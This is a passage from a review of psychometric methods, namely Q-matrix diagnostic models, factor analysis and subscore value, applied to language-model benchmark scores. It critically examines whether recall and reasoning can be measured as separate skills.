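| Analysis and decomposition | 42 | 173 | 83 |
| Synthesis and evaluation | 442 | 838 | 330 |
| Error diagnosis | 103 | 130 | 20 |
| Procedure execution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are hard to believe. They imply that only one of 500 competition problems requires a remembered definition, formula or procedure, and that none of the 2,599 questions requires carrying out a calculation step by step. Yet 62% supposedly require combining ideas and judging solutions. The labeling model may have listed only the distinctive skills each question requires and omitted recall and routine calculation. The study therefore has no evidence about procedure execution and almost none about recall in MATH500.

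For physics and chemistry, the researchers included columns for factual knowledge, conceptual understanding and procedural skill, which come closer to the distinction between recall and reasoning. But for those subjects they report how well the abilities match and predict accuracy, not whether a language model's factual knowledge differs from its procedural skill.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) separates knowledge from reasoning without a Q-matrix. Its researchers fitted one statistical model to answers on knowledge questions and another to answers on reasoning questions, which gave each AI system two ability scores in each scientific setting. The two scores were broadly correlated. The main exception was planning a molecule's synthesis by working backward from the molecule, where reasoning scores were far above knowledge scores. Because the two scales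 were fitted separately, they have no common unit, and a higher number for reasoning doesn't mean that a system reasons better than it remembers. The design also places each question in one category, although many questions require both knowledge and reasoning.

No published study appears to have fitted a diagnostic model with a Q-matrix built to separate recall from reasoning.

### When answers overrule the text

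A Q-matrix drafted from the wording of questions may not match what makes them difficult for language models, so Liu and colleagues used the models' answers to revise it. They began with 4,491 models and 1,324 questions from a public leaderboard, then removed every model and every question with less than 5% correct. A program sorted the remaining 903 questions into 28 groups, so each question started with one skill.

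Their algorithm then repeats three steps. It draws a likely mastery profile for each language model, reconsiders every entry in the Q-matrix, and updates each question's success rates for language models with and without the required skills. For an entry that starts at zero, the log-odds of changing it to one are

(log-likelihood with a one − log-likelihood with a zero) − ln(0.9/0.1)

The last term, about 2.2, comes from the researchers' decision to give each original entry a 90% chance of being right. The answers must therefore favor a new skill by a factor of more than nine. Because the evidence accumulates over 2,765 language models, an average log-likelihood gain of 0.0008 per model is enough.

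The answers often confirmed the draft. For example, a question about powers of the imaginary unit i kept its single label, complex numbers. In other cases the answers added a plausible label. The program had labeled a question about the point on a parabola closest to the origin as range of functions, and the answers added solving equations, which the solution requires. The answers also replaced some labels. For a question about two quadratic equations with a common root, the draft listed complex numbers, probably because r³ = 1 appears in the solution, but the revised matrix lists solving equations and the range of functions instead.

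Other changes make less sense. The answers led to the label "Game Theory with Integers" being added to a question about the domain of a square-root function, which the researchers interpret as a sign of "strategic distance logic". But the question takes two lines of algebra and involves no game. For another question, the researchers themselves call two of the added labels noise.

DINA can add an irrelevant skill to a question because it uses only data on which answers are correct. If the language models credited with game theory also do better on the square-root question, labeling that question with game theory improves the fit, even if those models are just stronger at mathematics in general. A revised Q-matrix may therefore describe which questions the same language models tend to pass rather than which steps the questions require.

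The estimated error rates also suggest that the 28 skills leave out a lot. On the average question, language models with every listed skill still failed about half the time. Those without a required skill succeeded 15% of the time, even though MATH questions have no answer options to guess from.

### Strengths and weaknesses in the profiles

Liu and colleagues averaged the profiles of language models that share a base model, the trained model that other developers start from. Qwen models had average mastery probabilities of about 0.55 to 0.75 on most skills. DeepSeek models varied more across skills, averaging 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but 0.20 for vector operations. Gemma, LLaMA, Phi and several other families mostly fell between 0.25 and 0.45.

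Newer generations usually did better, but LLaMA-2 models outperformed LLaMA-3 models. Their raw accuracy was also higher, at 28.5% against 12% to 16% for the LLaMA-3 generations. The 5% cutoff might explain this by excluding weak LLaMA-2 models. Suppose 90 of 100 LLaMA-2 models scored 3% and ten scored 28%. Their average would be 5.5%, but only the ten would remain after the cutoff, raising the average to 28%. Errors in recording each model's base model could have a similar effect. In either case, the profile wouldn't show what Meta's newer models had lost.

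In finance, the profiles and the ordinary scores ranked the models differently. Kuang and colleagues counted a concept as mastered if its estimated probability of mastery was above 0.9. GLM-4 answered 63% of questions correctly but mastered the most concepts, 40 of 70. A version of ByteDance's Doubao answered 84% correctly but mastered 34. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 84%, but its strengths were in general accounting topics such as leases, while Doubao's were in financial management.

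Such contrasts are useful if they are real, but three questions are very few for each concept. As a test of the method, the researchers looked at two concepts that Claude 3.5 had apparently not mastered, and confirmed that it had answered all six questions incorrectly. Claude 3.5 was right on 74% of the whole test. If its errors were scattered at random, it would still miss all three questions on about

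70 × 0.26³ ≈ 1.2

concepts. Two such failures are therefore weak evidence of a specific gap. Five auditing experts mostly agreed on which concepts the six questions tested, which supports the labels but doesn't make the sample any larger.

The mastery figures are also difficult to interpret as success rates. ChatGLM3 answered 34% of the questions correctly, about 71 of 210, yet supposedly mastered 17 concepts. If mastery meant 90% success on a concept's own three questions, those concepts would account for 46 of its correct answers. It would then have got only 16% of the other questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The diagnostic model estimates mastery of each concept partly from answers about other concepts, which may explain the mismatch.

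Arda and colleagues' SkillEval offers a more convincing comparison, between 81 base models and versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. After a strict correction for testing 100 skills, scores on 14 differed between the two groups. Eleven were higher in the trained versions, and most of those involved following instructions. This fits with the skills' names being roughly right, although the ordinary score on the instruction-following benchmark would probably have shown much the same thing.

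### Why a stable score may not measure the named skill

SkillEval turns the Q-matrix and the answers into profiles with a neural version of a diagnostic model:

P(correct) = sigmoid(f(a(θ − d) ⊙ q))

Here θ is a list of 100 mastery values between 0 and 1, d is the question's difficulty on each skill, and q is the question's row in the Q-matrix. The symbol ⊙ multiplies lists entry by entry, so only the skills listed in q count. The number a measures how sharply the question separates strong language models from weak ones, and f is a small neural network whose weights can't be negative, so more mastery never lowers the predicted chance of success. The sigmoid turns the result into a probability. The program estimates a and d from the question's text, so it can make predictions for new questions.

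When Arda and colleagues trained this model five times from different random starting points, the scores for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. For IRTNet, a rival method with several hundred unnamed dimensions, the correlation was about zero. It rose to only 0.10 to 0.43 after the team rotated IRTNet's results to match one another as closely as possible.

The difference matters because nobody can interpret a profile that changes with every run. But the stability comes largely from the fixed Q-matrix, which ties each column to the same questions every time. Swapping the column names "Quadratic Formula" and "Word Count Constraints" would leave every number unchanged, including the correlation of 0.96. Columns of randomly chosen questions would probably give stable scores too, because each would reflect how well a language model did on a fixed set of questions.

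A better test is whether a skill score predicts success on new questions that need the same skill. The average correlation was 0.73, but a language model that is good at everything will have high skill scores and high accuracy everywhere. In an appendix, the team therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure whether a language model with an unusually high skill score for its general level also does unusually well on that skill's new questions. The table gives the averages for the 41 skills with at least ten new questions. For the last column, the team shuffled which new questions belonged to which skill within each benchmark.

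| Held constant | Real skills | Shuffled skills |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of the 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not reported |

Much of the 0.35 apparently reflects differences between benchmarks, since shuffled skills reach 0.22. The skills carry some information beyond benchmark scores, but almost none after controlling for accuracy on the benchmarks' existing subtasks. This is a strict control, because a subtask such as algebra may itself capture a real skill. Even so, the 100 named skills add little to what an evaluator can learn from the 38 subtask scores.

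On unseen questions, SkillEval's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, was 72.15%, compared with about 75% for IRTNet. IRTNet can use all its dimensions for every question, while SkillEval can use only the listed skills. Arda and colleagues think this restriction is worth the lower AUROC, and the results for comparing language models give them some support. SkillEval's predicted scores on MATH had a correlation of 0.977 with the real ones, compared with 0.852 for IRTNet. Choosing the most promising language model for each question gave 65.7% correct answers, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest one.

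SkillEval predicted individual answers almost as well without a separate profile for each model. In a test on 200 new language models, it reached an AUROC of 0.682 when it gave every model the same average profile, and 0.693 when it used each model's own answers to 7,618 questions. Most of the predictive success came from knowing which questions are hard for models in general.

That result casts doubt on the comparison in *Beyond Scores*. Zhang and colleagues calculated AUROCs separately for each language model and report values of 0.77 to 0.89 on unseen mathematics questions, against 0.50 for predictions from overall accuracy. Overall accuracy gives the same prediction for every question put to a given language model, so it can't rank the questions and must score 0.50. A fairer baseline would use the same skill labels to predict which questions are hard, but give every language model the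 same profile.

The researchers also compared abilities across benchmarks. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten questions in all three benchmarks, 14 had a rank correlation above 0.5 for every pair. Knowledge retrieval wasn't among the 19 because only one MATH500 question had that label. The comparison didn't control for overall accuracy, so most of the agreement could have come from some language models being stronger in general.

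Kuang and colleagues calculated FinCDM's most impressive figure, an AUROC of 0.987, by comparing the diagnostic model's output with the same answers they had used to fit it. A flexible model can do well on that test by reproducing chance errors, so the figure doesn't show how well the model predicts answers to new questions.

SkillEval's skills also transferred poorly to one new benchmark. Its training left out all the instruction-following questions and a set of reasoning stories. When SkillEval then chose language models for the stories, it did as well as always using the strongest model. For the instruction-following questions, it did slightly worse than choosing at random. Some of the required skills had no training questions, but this affected only 23% of the instruction-following questions, so it can't explain the whole failure.

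### A Q-matrix for recall and reasoning

A study of recall and reasoning would need process columns from the start, and separate columns for different bodies of knowledge. It would also need some questions that require only one attribute, because without them the diagnostic model couldn't distinguish certain profiles. The table shows a small version with two subjects.

| Kind of question | Chemistry facts | Bird anatomy facts | Multi-step reasoning |
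|---|---|---|---|
| State a rarely mentioned property of a compound | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State how many tendons a bone supports | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Derive a result from chemistry facts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same kind of derivation, with the facts supplied | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Infer how a bird can move from its anatomy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same kind of inference, with the facts supplied | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The test would need several questions of each kind, all newly written so that no language model could remember the answers. The fact questions should be obscure enough, and the derivations long enough, for models to perform differently on them. If every model can reason through the problems, the last column can't explain any failures.

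Supplying the facts also helps check the Q-matrix. Given the facts, language models that reason equally well should do about equally well on chemistry derivations, whether or not they have the chemistry attribute. If a gap remains, the lists of facts are incomplete or the chemistry column measures something other than missing facts. As a second check, a model's reasoning score from the chemistry questions should predict its success on the bird questions, even after the evaluator accounts for overall accuracy. If it doesn't, "multi-step reasoning" may be two separate skills.

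Evaluators should also give language models enough space to write out their reasoning. FinCDM required them to return only a letter and limited each response to 64 tokens. A language model that needs written steps to reach an answer may then appear to lack the skill.

### Language models as a sample of test-takers

Psychometricians usually assume that each test-taker provides separate evidence. Language models can have far more in common than pupils who share a teacher, because developers often start from the same base model and adjust it slightly. Hundreds of entries on a public leaderboard may therefore have the same parametric knowledge and gaps.

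Survey researchers have a rough formula for how much information such a sample contains. If n test-takers fall into groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between members of a group, the sample gives about as precise an average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent test-takers. Suppose SkillEval's 3,811 language models came from 40 equally large groups with a correlation of 0.5. They would then be worth about 79 independent ones. The group sizes and the correlation are invented, and a diagnostic model estimates more than averages, but the loss could easily be that large.

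Dependence between models can also add false skills to the Q-matrix. If a base model saw little modular arithmetic in training, 500 adjusted copies of it may all fail the same questions. An algorithm that revises the Q-matrix will treat these failures as 500 pieces of evidence that the questions share a skill, when they are only one. This is a particular risk with Liu and colleagues' method because its threshold is low.

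Arda and colleagues found signs that such patterns vary by family. They looked for pairs of skills in which nearly every model with the rarer skill also has the more common one. For example, 52 of the 55 language models that had mastered dice probabilities had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but most models that had mastered the divisibility rules had not mastered dice probabilities. When the team searched separately within the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families, any two families shared only 9% to 31% of the pairs found in either. A pattern in the pooled data may therefore reflect which families are common more than how skills depend on one another.

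The smaller studies have less duplication but too few test-takers. Kuang and colleagues had 30 language models for 210 questions, whereas Tatsuoka's fraction data had 536 pupils and only a handful of problems. A long test helps researchers describe each test-taker, but they need many test-takers to estimate the properties of each question. Even small studies can contain duplication. In *Beyond Scores*, 19 of the 41 language models are versions of Qwen, including several base models and adjusted copies of them.

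These samples also contain few systems near today's frontier. SkillEval's data come from a 2025 collection in which the best system answered 61.6% of the test questions correctly. The smaller studies include leading commercial systems, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none from 2026. Giving the old tests to current systems wouldn't help much. Language models averaged 26% in the MATH study, but the best systems now do so well even on olympiad problems that they would probably get a one in nearly every column. Only a few companies build such systems, so there are too few independent test-takers to estimate a new Q-matrix from frontier models alone.

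Researchers can reduce the problem by fitting the diagnostic model to some families of language models and testing it on others, instead of splitting the language models at random. They can also create test-takers that differ in known ways. Arda and colleagues note that establishing which skills depend on others would take experiments that train particular skills. Such experiments could also test whether the columns are named accurately. A team could train one copy of a base model on chemistry facts and another on logic puzzles without any chemistry, then give both the test sketched above. If the names are accurate, the first copy should gain mainly in chemistry facts and the second in reasoning.

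## Do AI scores contain enough independent variation for separate skill scores?

SkillEval scores every language model on 100 skills, whether or not the models differ in that many ways. If the models that do well on one skill also do well on all the others, most of those scores give the same information as the total score.

Factor analysis can check for this. It starts from a table of test scores and looks for the smallest number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that can reproduce the correlations between the tests. With one factor, a model's score on test j, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

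xⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

Here g is the model's position on the factor, and the loading λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on it. The term eⱼ covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If these specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If the actual correlation is 0.85, the two tests share something besides g, and the analyst may need a second factor. If recall and reasoning were separate skills, knowledge tests would correlate with one another more than g predicts, and so would reasoning tests.

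Some researchers use principal component analysis instead. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, but it doesn't separate variation the tests share from variation specific to each test. Percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

### One dimension dominates

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 language models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed 19 models on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA-Diamond and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. The first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of tests of human abilities.

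*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) later reported a similar result from 96 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance. This doesn't independently confirm the 75% figure, because both sets of scores came from Artificial Analysis.

All three studies used parallel analysis to decide how many dimensions to keep. The analyst generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps a component only if it is larger than 95% of the corresponding components from the random scores. Zhu's first component carried as much variation as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks, far above the chance level of 1.79. The second carried only 0.91, below its chance level of 1.57. Krakauer also found support for only one dimension, as did Haznitrama and colleagues.

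Even if one factor explains 75% of the variance on a benchmark, that leaves room for real differences between models. A model's score will typically differ from the factor's prediction by √0.25 = 0.5 standard deviations, which is 7.5 points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

Two near-zero correlations seem to contradict the general pattern, but both come from small samples. Krakauer reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro among the nine models with scores on all six benchmarks in the comparison, and suggests that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between average benchmark scores and a test in which models complete a pattern of pictures, but they gave that test to only ten models. With so few models, a correlation near zero is compatible with a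 true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. HumanEval may also have become too easy to separate the recent models that have MMLU-Pro scores, which would weaken its correlation with other tests.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks. Among seven released between April and September 2024, it explained 77%. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers who had all been building larger models in much the same way, then began to specialize in different designs, coding and long reasoning. Among four models released after that, the first component explained 64% of the variance on a set of four benchmarks.

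These samples are too small to establish a decline. In Krakauer's parallel analysis, randomly shuffled scores for seven models on four benchmarks produced a first component of 64% or more about one time in 20. The 64% for the newest group, which had only four models, could therefore be noise. The fall from 92% to 77% is more interesting, but a few unusual models could have caused it.

Krakauer also subtracted the general component and looked at what remained. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, which Krakauer interprets as a trade-off between skills such as knowledge and coding. But subtraction forces most of this result. When all the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, as they did here, a model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a high one has to be balanced by low ones. For K benchmarks with equally variable remainders, the average correlation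 must be

−1 / (K − 1)

or −0.25 for five benchmarks. Krakauer found −0.24. The average is therefore no evidence of trade-offs, although the pattern around it may be informative. MATH and GPQA-Diamond still had a positive correlation, as did GSM8K and HumanEval.

### Model size and release date

Larger models tend to do better on nearly every test, and this alone could produce a general factor. Kearns examined this in 4,395 models using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. The logarithm of a model's parameter count explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a proxy for size.

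Controlling for size weakened the correlations between tasks less than this conclusion suggests. Their average fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Suppose size explains 30% of the variance on each of two tasks, which is within the range Kearns found. A correlation of 0.64 then becomes

(0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.49

so the tasks would still have a lot in common among models of equal size.

Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But Kearns had also changed the scale of the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped way in which accuracy rises with size. With the new scale but without size in the model, the three factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The new scale, rather than the separation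 of size from capability, therefore seems to have removed the dominant factor.

Calling model size a confound also assumes that size is separate from ability. If larger models recall more and reason better, size helps explain why the general factor exists, but doesn't make the factor an illusion.

Developers of leading models seldom publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date explained about half of the variation in the dominant factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change was very wide, from a rise of five points to a fall of 33. Krakauer's figure fell from 90% to 77% after a similar adjustment. One dimension still dominated in both cases. Zhu notes that the trend contains real progress.

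### Are there separate knowledge and reasoning factors?

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three correlated factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. They acknowledge that the statistical fit was somewhat poor. None of the three was a knowledge factor. WikiFact, a test of facts, loaded on comprehension, while TruthfulQA, which they had also labeled as a knowledge test, loaded on reasoning, and MMLU loaded on both.

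The reasoning factor also depended heavily on two models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored 3.11 and 3.58 standard deviations above average, and no other model scored above 1.04. These two versions of one model accounted for about 78% of the factor's variation, based on the sum of squares of the 29 published scores. The factor may mostly reflect what OpenAI had done differently by 2022.

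*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight factors from 60 models and 44 tasks. Two of them are named "Domain QA", for specialist knowledge, and "Grad-level reasoning", but they don't cleanly separate recall from reasoning. GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems, loads on the knowledge factor at 0.46. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, loads on the reasoning factor at 0.42, as strongly as a test of synthetic reasoning puzzles does.

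The eight factors were fairly stable when the team left out 30% of the models. But the method required the factors to be uncorrelated, so the result can't show that the skills are independent. The team also used a lenient rule to choose the number of factors, based partly on keeping any component that accounts for more variation than a single test. With 44 tests and only 60 models, random scores would produce more than a dozen such components.

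Imposing the distinction in advance didn't work either. Kearns reports that in 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to fit separate factors for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge to the scores of 591 models, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The version that did fit had a general factor and a second factor that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing.

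None of the published factor analyses reviewed here cleanly separates knowledge from reasoning, perhaps partly because they start from benchmark totals and most benchmarks mix the two. GPQA, for example, requires a lot of specialist knowledge and some reasoning, according to ADeLe's ratings. Kearns's analysis used BIG-Bench Hard, in which few tasks depend mainly on knowledge. Factor analysis can't find a knowledge factor without several tests that have little in common except their reliance on knowledge.

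### When a skill score is worth reporting

A score for part of a test, which psychometricians call a subscore, can be useful even when one factor dominates. In *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, Feinberg and Wainer (2014) advise against reporting a subscore if it is too unreliable to believe or if the total score already contains its information.

*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005; journal version 2008) proposed a way to weigh these two problems together. The method estimates a test-taker's true subscore, which is the average they would get over endless equivalent sets of questions. An examiner can predict it from the observed subscore or from the total score. The better predictor removes more of the squared error that would result from predicting the group's average subscore for everyone.

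For the observed subscore, the share of error removed equals its reliability. For the total, it is

(true correlation)² × reliability of the total

where the true correlation is the one between subscore and total without measurement error. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, states the rule: the subscore adds value if its reliability is larger than the total's figure.

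Suppose a test's total has a reliability of 0.95, and its true correlation with a reasoning subscore is also 0.95. The total then removes

0.95² × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

of the error. A reasoning subscore with a reliability of 0.80 removes less, so the examiner would estimate reasoning better by ignoring the reasoning score and using the total. A subscore with a reliability of 0.95 passes the test. It leaves 5% of the error, compared with 14.3% for the total.

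Reliability depends largely on length. If a test is n times as long as one with reliability r, and the added questions are of the same kind, its reliability becomes

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 20 questions give a skill score a reliability of 0.80, the score needs about 30 to match the total's 0.857 and 95 to reach 0.95. A school exam can't give every skill 95 questions. AI benchmarks often have hundreds or thousands, and Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, notes that measurement error becomes vanishingly small on tests that long. HLE-Diamond has 500 questions on knowledge and 500 on reasoning, so on the same assumptions each half would have a reliability of 0.99. These subscores could add information even if their true correlation with the total were 0.98.

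Like SkillEval's stable skill scores, a subscore that passes Haberman's test may still not measure the skill it is named after.

Zhu's results suggest that current benchmark scores contain a little information beyond a simple average. Zhu predicted models' results on each of four benchmarks of professional or multi-step computer work from their results on the other 11. A simple average explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks slightly better. This advantage held for linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. Parallel analysis had rejected the extra factors, so a dimension can be too weak to pass that test and still improve predictions a little.

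### How the choice of models changes the answer

A sample that runs from weak old models to strong new ones will almost always show a large general factor, because the newer models are better at everything. That gap between old and new is absent when someone is choosing between two models released in the same month.

Suppose a language model's true score on each of two skills is its general level plus a part specific to that skill. The specific parts have a standard deviation of three points. Each skill is tested with 500 questions, so at 80% accuracy luck adds variation with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points to each score. The total is the average of the two scores. The table uses invented numbers to compare a broad sample of models with a group released together.

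| | Broad sample | Released together |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of general level | 15 points | 3 points |
| True correlation between the two skills | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Reliability of each subscore | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Error removed by the total | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The skills are equally distinct in both groups, but they look almost identical in the broad sample. The subscore passes Haberman's test narrowly in the broad sample and easily among models released together, even though it is less reliable there. The result depends on the size of the skill-specific differences. If their standard deviation were one point instead of three, the subscore would fail the test among models released together, with a reliability of 0.76 against 0.81 for the total.

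Small changes to the sample can also have large effects in real data. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, the dominant factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, although the number of rows with complete data fell only from 96 to 89. The share is therefore too unstable to quote with much precision.

Developers also affect the sample because, as Kearns points out, they may release only the models that do well in their own tests. If a company releases only models whose combined knowledge and reasoning score is above a cutoff, a model with weak knowledge will be released only if its reasoning is strong. Among released models near the cutoff, the two skills will then look more opposed than they are.

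### One factor doesn't mean one process

Factor analysis describes differences between models, so it can't show how any one model produces its answers. Krakauer makes a similar distinction for human intelligence. "Psychometric g" is the statistical fact that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, while "psychological g" is a single ability that would explain this pattern. Psychologists have proposed several ways the pattern could arise without a single ability. Different tests may draw on overlapping sets of many small processes, or separate abilities may strengthen one another as a person develops.

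For language models, differences in company budgets are a simpler explanation. A company with a large budget can buy more training text, which improves recall, and more training on worked problems, which improves reasoning. Recall and reasoning scores would then rise together across companies even if the two skills used entirely separate parts of each model.

Researchers could also make the reverse mistake of concluding from two dimensions that models use two internal processes. Suppose they extend the training experiment suggested earlier to 100 copies of one base model, and choose each copy's amounts of chemistry and logic training at random and independently. A factor analysis of the copies' scores would probably find two dimensions, one for chemistry and one for logic, because the two kinds of training varied separately. It would probably find them even if every copy used the same internal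 process for both kinds of question.
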